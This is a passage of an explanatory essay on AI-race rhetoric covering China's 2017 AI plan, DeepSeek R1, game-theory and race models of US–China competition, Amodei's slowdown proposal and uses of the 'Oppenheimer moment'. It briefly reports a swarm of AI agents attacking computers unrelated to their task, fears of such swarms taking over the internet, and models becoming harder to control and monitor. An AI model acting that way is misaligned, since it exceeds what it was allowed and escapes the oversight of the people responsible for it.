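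The policy documents give the story limited support. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) shows that officials completed the plan on July 8, six weeks after Ke Jie's last game. A national plan that many ministries have to approve takes longer than that to write, so his defeat can hardly have prompted it, though the 2016 match might have. In their opening assessment of China's strategic situation, the drafters cite the AI strategies of the major developed countries, China's need for a new engine of economic growth, and its aging population, but do not mention Go. They also list AI programs that were already running. One belonged to "Internet Plus", a 2015 policy that named AI as a priority before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol.

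China's AI plan had other influences too. *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a study from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, cites evidence that Chinese officials used American AI strategy as a reference point. This still fits an account of rivalry with the United States, but with government reports as the prompt instead of a Go match. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), Creemers, Triolo and colleagues also see bureaucratic motives, since the Ministry of Science and Technology was losing influence and the plan gave it a new role. Rogier Creemers, who wrote the paper's opening part, thinks the plan was "not a moonshot", because the moon landing had one clear goal and the plan was closer to a Christmas list.

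AlphaGo may still have influenced the policy, since officials would be unlikely to write in a State Council document that a foreign game program had frightened them. Lee's evidence is better on private money and enthusiasm than on policy. He reports that Chinese investors supplied 48 percent of the world's AI venture funding in 2017, more than American investors for the first time. AlphaGo probably made it easier to fund and publicize a policy that China had already begun.

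### DeepSeek and the American reaction

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. The company claimed that R1 performed about as well as leading Western models and needed a fraction of the money and computing power, according to *'AI's Sputnik Moment'* (2025) from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a security think tank. Within a week, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who was advising Trump, posted that "DeepSeek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment". Hetzner's *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'* (2025) reported the remark on the morning of January 27.

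That day the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17 percent of its value, or nearly $600 billion, and The Daily Beast put the losses across technology stocks at $1 trillion. Investors were worried that good models might need far fewer of Nvidia's chips than they had assumed, which was a different fear from the one in 1957. Needing fewer chips would be bad for Nvidia but good for anyone who wanted to use AI.

In *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, Meyer (2025) wrote that the administration seemed to have been caught by surprise. Trump called R1 a "wakeup call" for American companies and also praised DeepSeek's openness, while his AI adviser, David Sacks, urged people not to panic. Congress was divided. Senator Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, used the Sputnik comparison to argue that Congress should act, according to The Diplomat (2025). Bloomberg Government's *China's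 DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* reported that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, thought the country was "on the right track".

People drew at least four conclusions from the same event:

- More spending: CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, recommended more public incentives for AI, including open-source projects and everyday applications, in preference to retaliation against China.
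- Less regulation: The Lexington Institute's *China's DeepSeek AI Coup* took R1 as support for Trump's promise to end "needless AI regulations". Lina Khan, who had chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, was skeptical of such arguments, according to NYU Stern's *How to Respond to the Chinese AI Challenge* (2025).
- Tighter chip controls: John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, objected that DeepSeek was exploiting American technology and called for stronger export controls.
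- Chip controls had failed: Critics pointed out that R1 appeared after years of American limits on chip sales to China. Reason's *Is This New Chinese AI a 'Sputnik Moment'?* (2025) put DeepSeek's efficiency down to those limits, which had forced its engineers to do more with weaker chips.

Only the first of these resembles the United States' response to Sputnik in 1958, which was to spend public money and create new agencies. Someone who uses the phrase to argue for deregulation is invoking the alarm over Sputnik but proposing a different response. The two conclusions about chips depend on which chips DeepSeek had and what it could have done with more of them, and the history of Sputnik has no bearing on either question.

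Many of the people who cited R1 had held the same views before it came out, much as McClure already had an education bill before Sputnik. Andreessen had already argued against AI safety regulation on the grounds that China might win. Kowatek's *How DeepSeek changed Silicon Valley's AI landscape* notes that his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, also had large investments in companies that publish open models. This doesn't make him wrong, but the Air Force's missile estimates are a reason to check claims of a gap when the people making them stand to gain.

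### Who was behind whom

Unlike the Soviet Union, which was first into orbit, DeepSeek was not first to anything comparable. Its R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in a long chain of text before it answers, and OpenAI had released an early version of such a model, o1, in September 2024. R1 followed four months later, which puts DeepSeek in the position of the United States, which launched Explorer 1 about four months after Sputnik.

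R1 had a mixed record against o1. It scored higher on several public tests of mathematics and programming and cost about one twenty-seventh as much to use, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *China's AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems*, but there was evidence that it did worse in private tests of practical tasks. The most quoted figure, DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million, covers only the final training run of the model on which it built R1 and leaves out earlier research and experiments. Still, R1 showed that a Chinese company could follow closely at low cost, which many people in Silicon Valley had not expected.

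A single success also reveals little about how much a country can produce. The R-7 proved that the Soviet Union could build an ICBM, but Americans guessed wrong about how many it had. R1 likewise proved that DeepSeek could train a good model, but one model is poor evidence of how much AI China can build and run. The supply of chips is a better guide. Mint's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* puts the US share of the world's AI computing power at about 75 percent and China's at 15 percent.

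R1 also differs from Sputnik in who made it and how openly they shared the technology. The Soviet government launched Sputnik on a military rocket and kept the rocket's design secret. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and it published R1 under a license that lets anyone use and modify the model. American companies could run R1 on their own machines within days. At a House hearing, recorded in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, a former chair of the subcommittee nevertheless said that the Chinese Communist Party had developed DeepSeek. The party has great power over private firms and could demand DeepSeek's help, which is a good reason for caution about the company's products, but this does not make the release of R1 a state's demonstration of military reach.

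The best defense of the label is that a country can benefit from a fright even if it has misjudged the danger. The United States had no missile gap to close in 1957 either, but the shock led it to invest in science and education. This is a fair argument for research funding, but a weaker one for measures that are worthwhile only if the rival is ahead, such as dropping safety rules to save time. In any case, the United States did not repeat its 1958 response after R1. The closest equivalent, the Genesis Mission, came ten months later.

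### The phrase since then

In June 2025, ChinaFile's *Is China About to Produce the Next 'Sputnik Moment'?* asked experts whether the next shock would come from quantum computing, biotechnology, nuclear fusion or even flying cars. The phrase now has so many candidates that it means little more than impressive news from China.

Writers were still using the comparison for AI in 2026, with better data on the gap between American and Chinese models. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *من سبوتنيك إلى ديب سيك* ("From Sputnik to DeepSeek") cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the lead had changed hands more than once since early 2025 and that the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. A Foreign Policy article, which the Azerbaijani site Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля* summarizes in Russian, uses data from Epoch AI.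 By Epoch's measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and the best Chinese models trail by a few months. The two sources differ on whether China has ever led, but neither shows the United States far behind.

The Foreign Policy article draws a lesson from the missile gap of the 1950s, when American estimates of the number of Soviet missiles were wrong. It argues that Washington now risks the more basic mistake of measuring the wrong thing, because it compares the abilities of the best models while Beijing judges its success by how widely people and businesses use AI.

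Chinese state media reject the label. *Beyond Sputnik* (2026), which People's Daily Online published in July, blames the label on "Cold War mentality" and proposes "DeepSeek Moment" instead, to mean cheap, open technology that China develops for everyone's benefit and not to outcompete its rivals. That description has some basis, since DeepSeek released R1 for free. But the first paragraph of the State Council's 2017 plan sets the goal of building "China's first-mover advantage" in AI, and the plan also calls for AI to strengthen national defense.

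## The US–China arms race framing and its critics

Talk of Sputnik moments usually assumes that the United States and China are in a race over AI. Many people call it an arms race, a competition in which rivals build up weapons in response to each other, and infer that neither side can risk slowing down. In September 2026, however, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, accepted that the two countries are rivals but argued for slowing down. Whether a race rules out restraint depends on what each side wants and what it believes about the other.

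### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. Two states that only want to be safe can fall into it because each can see the other's forces but not the motive behind them. Each takes the other's buildup as proof of hostile intentions, and both end up poorer and less safe.

The American buildup that followed fears of a missile gap had put the United States far ahead by 1962, and historians count Khrushchev's wish to catch up among his reasons for sending missiles to Cuba.

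In a 1978 article another political scientist, Robert Jervis, explained why some rivalries suffer from the dilemma more than others. It is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states can't tell preparations for one from preparations for the other. A state can build coastal forts without alarming its neighbors, because forts can't be used to invade. The purpose of a data center is harder to judge, because its owner can use the same chips to design drugs or to find software flaws, and can then repair the flaws or exploit them. A rival couldn't tell these uses apart from satellite photographs.

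### One race, two games

Suppose the United States and China each choose between racing to build more powerful AI and holding back. The tables below give made-up scores for each outcome, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with the American score first. The first table shows a prisoner's dilemma.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

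If China holds back, the United States scores 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States scores 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. The United States therefore does better by racing whatever China does, and the same reasoning applies to China. Both countries race and score 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had held back. A promise to hold back does little here unless something deters breaking it, such as inspections backed by penalties or the prospect of dealing with the same rival many times.

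The second table shows a stag hunt, named after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who must cooperate to catch a stag, but who may each leave to chase a hare.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here racing alone is worth less than joint restraint. Racing is still the best reply to a rival who races, but holding back is now the best reply to a rival who holds back, so both mutual racing and mutual restraint can last. The choice depends on how much the United States trusts China to hold back. If it puts the probability of that at *p*, it can expect 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) from holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing, so holding back is better when *p* is above one half. Fear of losing raises that threshold. If holding back alone scored −2 instead of 1, *p* would have to be above 0.8.

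The statement "we are in a race" is true of the bottom right corner of both tables. Concluding from it that restraint is futile also requires assuming that the first table is right, meaning that winning alone beats joint restraint. Whether that assumption holds depends on how dangerous a hurried AI would be. Suppose that in the first table, if either country races, there is a probability *q* that an AI escapes control and both countries score 0. Racing alone is then worth 4(1 − *q*), which is less than the 3 points for joint restraint once *q* exceeds one quarter. Above that threshold, the risk turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, even if relations between the two countries haven't improved.

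### The case for winning

The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. The introduction begins by claiming that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". According to the plan, the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. The plan uses the space race as its precedent, but it does not describe a goal for AI equivalent to landing people on the moon.

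Trump put the same idea more bluntly at the UN General Assembly on September 22, 2026. "Whoever wins super intelligence, wins," he said, using his government's new official name for AI. RedState's *Trump* (2026) quotes the passage, in which he also rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology and promised to encourage it rather than rein it in. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express' opinion article *Who gets to set AI's speed?*

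There is a serious argument behind these slogans. Anthropic points out that the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech, repress dissidents, hack foreign governments and companies, and strengthen its army. Chinese laboratories have world-class researchers, and their models are not far behind. In Anthropic's view, they mainly lack computing power, which American export controls keep scarce. If the United States stopped on its own, China would soon close a gap of months, and the most capable AI would belong to a government with that record. In both tables, holding back alone is the worst outcome. The argument assumes only that China continues at its present pace, not that it has a crash program for AGI.

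In January 2026, after the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, Amodei likened selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In both cases, the seller gives a hostile dictatorship a source of power it couldn't easily make for itself. But the comparison overreaches by implicitly treating chips as close to weapons. A warhead has one use, while many exported chips would run shopping sites and office software. China also makes its own chips, though worse ones, and has had nuclear weapons since 1964.

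India's nuclear program is a closer precedent for controls on AI chips. Canada supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974. The exporting countries then agreed on common limits for nuclear sales. This history supports controls on dual-use exports even if a chip is not itself a weapon.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long opposed the controls, arguing that they push Chinese customers to build a rival industry, while sales keep them dependent on American technology. Eisenhower's officials hoped for similar influence from Atoms for Peace, but the Indian reactor shows the limits of that influence. Huang's point about a rival industry is stronger, because China has far more capacity to build one than India had in 1974. Nvidia also earns money from the sales, just as Anthropic benefits if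 its Chinese competitors are short of chips.

### Is it an arms race at all?

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defense analyst Paul Scharre rejected the label "arms race". Political scientists generally use the term for rivals whose military spending or forces grow abnormally fast, and armed forces spent much too small a share of their budgets on AI to qualify. Scharre still feared that armed forces would rush AI systems into service without enough testing. Hatz found in her review that most scholars who have studied the question also reject the label, because AI as a whole is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. They accept that an arms race in military uses of AI could occur within the wider competition, which some prefer to call a technology race.

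A RedState writer calls data centers the dreadnoughts of our time, after the battleships that Britain and Germany built against each other before 1914. He counts at least 4,767 data centers in the United States and 376 in China. But navies built dreadnoughts to sink other dreadnoughts, while the mere existence of an American data center does not harm a Chinese one. The count is also a poor measure of strength, since one data center may hold a thousand times as many chips as another.

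The political scientist Jeffrey Ding objects on a deeper level that being first may not matter much. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries have gained most from general-purpose technologies by spreading them throughout the economy. On his account, the United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century more because it trained large numbers of ordinary engineers who could put new machinery to use than because it made the great inventions. If AI follows the same pattern, a lead of a few months in the best model is worth far less than Trump and Bessent suppose, and the first country to reach AGI could still fall behind economically.

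Ding's cases all come from technologies that people had to improve themselves. If AI can do most of the work of improving AI, a small lead might grow instead of fading, and there is no historical example of that. Ding and the people who want to win the race therefore disagree largely about what AI will become, and counting patents or power stations won't settle that disagreement.

Calling the competition a race may also do harm. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who study the risks of AI at Cambridge, distinguished three dangers in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). Talk of a race can make governments feel insecure and less willing to cooperate, even if no race is under way. A real race would tempt developers to skimp on safety. Victory could concentrate power in very few hands. The first danger is a security dilemma caused by rhetoric rather than weapons. An official in Beijing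 who hears an American president say that the winner takes everything has a reason to try harder, whatever China had planned before.

The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, told the UN Security Council that the race is "not a law of nature". He is right in the sense that governments can change the incentives, for instance by making cheating easier to detect. But one government can't change them alone, and critics of the race still have to explain what the United States should do if China continues.

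### What China is trying to do

Chinese companies want AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called it his company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, did the same in February 2025. These statements are evidence about businesses, which may make them to attract staff and investors, as American companies do.

The Chinese government's aims are less clear. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of AGI and to its risks. The State Council's main AI policy since then, the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, is mostly about adoption. It sets a target of more than 90 percent use of smart devices and AI agents by 2030. That looks more like Ding's strategy than like a Manhattan Project, though a government that wanted to hide a crash program would publish the same sort of plan.

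China's small share of the world's computing power could mean that Beijing isn't racing to build AGI, or, as Anthropic believes, that export controls are holding back a country that would like to go faster. The way the government allocates its scarce chips would be a better test. If it took them from commercial services and gave them to one or two laboratories for very large training runs, that would be strong evidence of a race. For now, the public evidence supports only the weaker claim that several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI and that the government helps them while giving priority to everyday uses of AI.

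A one-sided American halt would be risky, but that doesn't show that China would refuse a mutual one. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities a "lead in AI" covers, how large it is and how long it lasts. He also asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that many Americans want. A state that expects to lose everything has little reason not to act first.

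### What the race models find

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built one of the first formal models of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the race ends when one succeeds. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Each unit of safety reduces its speed by one unit. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster. The model also includes a level of enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team is just as happy to see a rival win safely, to 1, where it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

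With two teams that know each other's capability, the safest level the leader can hold in equilibrium is easy to calculate:

safety = lead ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2. At an enmity of 1, the other team would rather win with any chance of survival than lose, so it drops every precaution. The leader can then stay ahead only with a safety level of about 0.2 or less, and at 0.2 the probability of disaster is 80 percent. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader can stay ahead with a safety level of 0.4. At an enmity of 0.2, it can maintain full safety, because the other team no longer gains enough from overtaking it to accept the risk.

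"Racing to the Precipice" finds that more teams and more enmity can raise the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. It also reports a surprising result, that teams run greater risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. A team that learns it is close behind has a reason to cut corners. This result concerns only knowledge of capabilities, so it is not an argument against inspectors who would reveal how careful each team is being.

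Stafford and colleagues (2022), whose work Hatz summarizes, combined the security dilemma of nuclear arms races with features of a patent race, such as uncertainty and the advantage of coming first. They also found that closely matched rivals are especially dangerous. More surprisingly, they found that spending on safety can increase the overall risk, because a developer who feels safer may release a less mature system sooner.

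A more recent two-player model comes from researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. As The New Indian Express describes it, the players' choices depend on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. Four situations can result. In the first, both sides pause, and in the second, both race. In the third, both would prefer to pause but fear being cheated, as in the stag hunt. In the fourth, which the researchers call "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up.

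Nobody can use these models to estimate how likely a disaster is, because nobody has measured enmity or the harm that losing control would do. Armstrong and his coauthors also assume that the first powerful AI ends the contest, which Ding would dispute. The models are more useful for showing which beliefs matter. In both the 2013 and Leuven models, "whoever wins, wins" is close to the most dangerous thing a leader can believe, because it maximizes the value of winning and leaves the least room for an agreement.

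### Amodei's case for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) used the rivalry with China to argue for restraint. He gave two reasons for slowing down. Since the summer, AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

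His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its competitors did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The third step is to try to coordinate with China. The New Indian Express describes four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

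Amodei claims that his plan to slow AI development is possible "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also urged the US government to block sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to Chinese buyers, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centers abroad. The New Indian Express objects that he wants the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time.

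The combination is less contradictory than it sounds. In the model of Armstrong and his coauthors, a leader can be more careful the larger its lead, and can't be careful at all without one. But safety in that model depends on the lead divided by enmity, so chip controls that doubled both the American lead and China's fear of losing would not improve safety. The New Indian Express reports a similar result for the Leuven model, in which the trailing side stops racing once it fears a catastrophe more, and cutting its chip supply does not have that effect. By the newspaper's count, Amodei wrote three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing AI incident data with Beijing.

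Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a slowdown that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should instead use the threat of trade restrictions to win a mutual deal. In terms of the stag hunt, joint restraint has to be worth more to China than racing, and it may not be if it leaves China permanently behind.

Trump rejected the essay for the opposite reason, calling efforts to slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Yet Amodei shares Trump's premise about China. In his November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still describes a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He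 proposes that American law set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

### Chinese replies

Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, answered Amodei's essay by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run *Global Times* called it "a 'Cold War playbook' for the AI sector", KPBS reported. The newspaper's editors saw an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", according to a longer quotation in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The complaint about containment is a fair description of the chip proposals but not of the rest of the plan, since the first step binds Anthropic itself and the third calls for talks with Beijing.

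Some Chinese commentators suspected Anthropic's motives before the September essay. When the company raised the idea of slowing frontier research in June, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that it had reportedly filed to go public only days earlier, at a valuation close to $1 trillion. A company near the front of the field stands to gain if everyone else has to stop. That is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to write and check the rules, but it doesn't show that the argument about risk is wrong.

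Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, responded in a personal blog post on September 13. He expects AI to surpass him at his own specialty, writing the low-level code that makes chips run models efficiently. He keeps working because other companies would build the same systems if he stopped. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he wrote, as translated in ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. This is the reasoning of the prisoner's dilemma, though he was describing competition between companies, not countries.

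Liu then wrote that Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI would be as serious as "letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies". His fear is the same one that Szilard had about Germany in 1939 and that Amodei has about the Chinese government, but he and Amodei reach opposite conclusions about who should have the technology. Liu wants DeepSeek to give capable models away so that no company can monopolize them. DeepSeek has neither endorsed the post nor asked him to remove it, and ChinaTalk found the reaction in Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supportive.

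## The Oppenheimer moment

People who speak of an "Oppenheimer moment" are comparing the makers of AI with J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the design of the first atomic bombs and later campaigned for controls on such weapons. They assume that the makers of AI have a choice, whereas Liu felt that he had no choice but to join the race. The phrase became common in July 2023, when Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* opened. People have since used it to argue for building AI weapons, for limiting them by treaty, and for putting AI under government control. Oppenheimer's record can support all three arguments because he took several positions in little more than a decade.

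### What Oppenheimer, Szilard and Rotblat did

Oppenheimer ran Los Alamos from 1943. In June 1945 he and three other physicists advised the government on the first use of the bomb. Some colleagues wanted to demonstrate it to Japan before using it on a city. The four answered that no demonstration was likely to end the war and that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that scientists had no special competence in political and military questions. Oppenheimer also helped plan how to drop the bomb so that it would cause the most destruction, according to the science magazine Nautilus.

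Oppenheimer's doubts became public after Hiroshima. In October 1945 he told President Truman, "I feel I have blood on my hands." *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026) recounts that Truman later called him a crybaby. In 1946 Oppenheimer was the main author of the Acheson–Lilienthal report on international control of atomic energy. In 1949 he chaired the committee of scientists that advised the government against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. Three months later, Truman ordered the work to go ahead. In 1954, after a hearing about his past Communist associations and his resistance to the hydrogen bomb, the Atomic Energy Commission revoked his security clearance. The Energy Department voided that decision in 2022.

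Oppenheimer never resigned in protest, and he dropped his objections to the hydrogen bomb in 1951, once other physicists had found a design that would work. Two of his Manhattan Project colleagues went further than he did in opposing nuclear weapons.

Leo Szilard, who had helped start the American bomb effort, tried in 1945 to prevent the bomb's use. In June he worked with James Franck, Glenn Seaborg and others in Chicago on a report that urged the government to demonstrate the bomb to Japan in an uninhabited place first. In July he circulated a petition to Truman, but it never reached the president. Nautilus puts the number of signatures between 70 and 155. Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, later recalled that Oppenheimer had talked him out of passing the petition around there.

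Rotblat had already left Los Alamos in late 1944, once it was clear that Germany's bomb project had failed. By his own account, he had heard Groves say at a dinner that March that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviets, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going. He spent much of his later life working for disarmament and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

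People who talk about an Oppenheimer moment usually have in mind the director of Los Alamos and his remorse. They leave out his advice of June 1945, and they tend to forget Szilard and Rotblat, who acted before the bomb fell. This may be partly because Oppenheimer told his own story so well. In a television documentary, he said that a line from Hindu scripture, "Now I am become Death", had come to him at the first test. A 2023 essay in Fortune, by a writer with a book about Oppenheimer, describes him as "scripting his own tragic role".

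### Nolan, Karp and Schallenberg

Nolan used the phrase as a warning about responsibility. At a panel after a screening in July 2023, he said that leading AI researchers "literally refer to this right now as their 'Oppenheimer Moment'", SYFY WIRE reported. He said they were looking to Oppenheimer's story to work out what scientists owe the world when their inventions may have unintended consequences. Nolan wanted technology companies to accept accountability and complained of innovators who "don't want to take responsibility" for what they create, according to Quartz. Den of Geek's *Christopher Nolan* reports that he found the researchers' self-awareness hopeful.

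He named none of the researchers, so nobody can tell how many of them used the phrase or what they meant to do about it. Oppenheimer's own case also suggests that self-awareness is a weak safeguard. He thought harder than most about the bomb he was making, and he still recommended its use.

Later that month Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, drew the opposite conclusion in a New York Times essay, *Our Oppenheimer Moment* (Karp, 2023). Palantir sells data analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies, which use it for tasks such as selecting targets. Karp accepts that worries about AI are "not unjustified" and quotes Oppenheimer's remark that the physicists "have known sin". But he argues that the United States must build AI weapons anyway, because its adversaries won't stop to debate the matter. He criticizes engineers in Silicon Valley who will write software to place advertisements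 but refuse to write it for the Marines. He also says that a country must be able to credibly threaten force to negotiate well.

Karp begins with Oppenheimer but ends with Einstein's 1939 letter, which he cites as a model of quick action. The letter suits his argument better than the Oppenheimer example, since the scientists in 1939 were asking for a weapon because they feared a rival. He doesn't mention that Einstein came to regret signing it. Karp also says that his company has a stake in the debate. The Nation (2025) later accused him of supporting "a new global technological arms race". He would probably not dispute this, since he wrote in the essay that an arms race had already begun.

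The Austrian foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, used the same words in April 2024 to ask for limits on the kind of weapon that Karp wants to build. He was opening a conference in Vienna on autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets with little or no human involvement. *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law*, published by Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty on such weapons, reports that delegates from 144 states attended. "This is the 'Oppenheimer moment' of our generation!" Schallenberg said. He called for international rules to ensure that people, not machines, decide "who lives and who dies". The conference summary repeated the phrase, Dawn reported, and its final statement committed the group to work for a legal instrument on autonomous weapons.

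The Star's *AI faces its 'Oppenheimer Moment' during killer robot arms race* (2024) explains the reference by noting that Oppenheimer later advocated controls on nuclear arms. Schallenberg also warned, in remarks quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation*, that the "preventative window" was closing, but the United States had already destroyed two cities by the time Oppenheimer asked for controls. The report that Szilard and his colleagues wrote in June 1945, before the bombings, is a closer precedent for acting in time. Even that comparison may be too optimistic, because armies in Ukraine and Gaza were already using algorithms to help choose targets when the conference met.

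Karp and Schallenberg both want safeguards on AI and disagree mainly about when to negotiate them. Karp would limit how freely AI programs can connect themselves to power grids and defense networks, and he wants the machine to remain "subordinate to its creator". But he would build first and negotiate from strength, while Schallenberg would agree on rules before the weapons spread. Oppenheimer described the build-first approach at his 1954 hearing, in a passage Karp quotes. He said that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded.

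The history gives Karp's order little support. In 1946 the United States alone had the bomb, and the Soviet Union still rejected its plan for international control. Schallenberg's order has worked at least once, in 1995, when governments banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely. But they were giving up much less than they would with autonomous weapons. Karp is also right that one country's restraint does not bind the others. That would take a treaty, which Schallenberg was asking for.

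### Altman as Oppenheimer

Sam Altman himself encouraged the comparison with Oppenheimer. In a 2019 interview that the New York Times published in 2023, he described the Manhattan Project as on the scale of OpenAI, "the level of ambition we aspire to". He also paraphrased Oppenheimer: "Technology happens because it is possible." Fox Business' *Tech giant Sam Altman compares powerful AI research to dawn of nuclear* (2023) repeats both remarks. He had also told reporters that he and Oppenheimer share a birthday, according to New York Magazine's *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* (2023).

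The paraphrase changes Oppenheimer's meaning. He had said that people find the deep things in science because it is possible to find them. That is plausible for a discovery such as fission, which several laboratories were close to making in 1938, but much less plausible for a technology. Fission made the bomb possible, but the bomb existed by 1945 because the American government decided to pay for it, which the German government did not.

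When Nolan's film came out, Altman posted that he had hoped it would inspire children to become physicists but that it "really missed the mark on that". New York Magazine's profile found this odd because Altman had compared himself with Oppenheimer for years, and Oppenheimer spent the second half of his life struggling with shame and regret. In the same months, Altman was asking for an international regulator modeled on the IAEA, which is closer to what Oppenheimer did after 1945. But Altman continued to run OpenAI, which he wanted regulated, while Oppenheimer worked on international control after leaving Los Alamos.

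By December 2025 Altman's tone had changed. At a lunch in New York, someone asked him whether he felt like Oppenheimer. He answered that AI would "transform the trajectory of human history" and that he felt the weight of responsibility, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail. His earlier remarks had been about ambition, but now he also accepted the moral burden, though he made no commitments.

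### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, quit Anthropic after four months and, in a series of posts, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that they continue because they haven't absorbed what that means and because they are racing one another. Nautilus concluded that AI scientists "seem to be having their own Oppenheimer moment".

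Coxon resembles Rotblat much more than Oppenheimer, because he gave up his part in the work before the disaster he feared. The largest difference is that Coxon left in order to state his reasons, while Rotblat had to keep quiet about his. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend), publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed in his job, which is nearer to Oppenheimer's position. There is a good argument for staying, since a company that loses its most worried employees may become less careful. But Oppenheimer lost his influence as an insider when he opposed something the government badly wanted.

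Reuters called the resignation a turning point. Four days later Amodei published his essay on slowing down, and the heads of several rival companies backed parts of it. Coxon may not have caused this, since Amodei's stated reasons went back to the summer and OpenAI had admitted on September 3 that its models were becoming harder to control and monitor. Coxon probably did more to bring the issue to the public than to change Amodei's mind. President Trump dismissed the alarm as a "hoax".

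### Who decides

Ten days after Coxon left, the business commentator Scott Galloway asked in his column *Oppenheimer, Inc* (2026) whether in 1946 we would "have let Robert Oppenheimer raise money from Sequoia Capital" and start selling nuclear weapons. Oppenheimer worked for a government at war. He couldn't sell the bomb, and the state could end his career by withdrawing his security clearance. Mint calls the bomb project and AI development "polar opposites" because the US government started the bomb project, oversaw it and understood the science.

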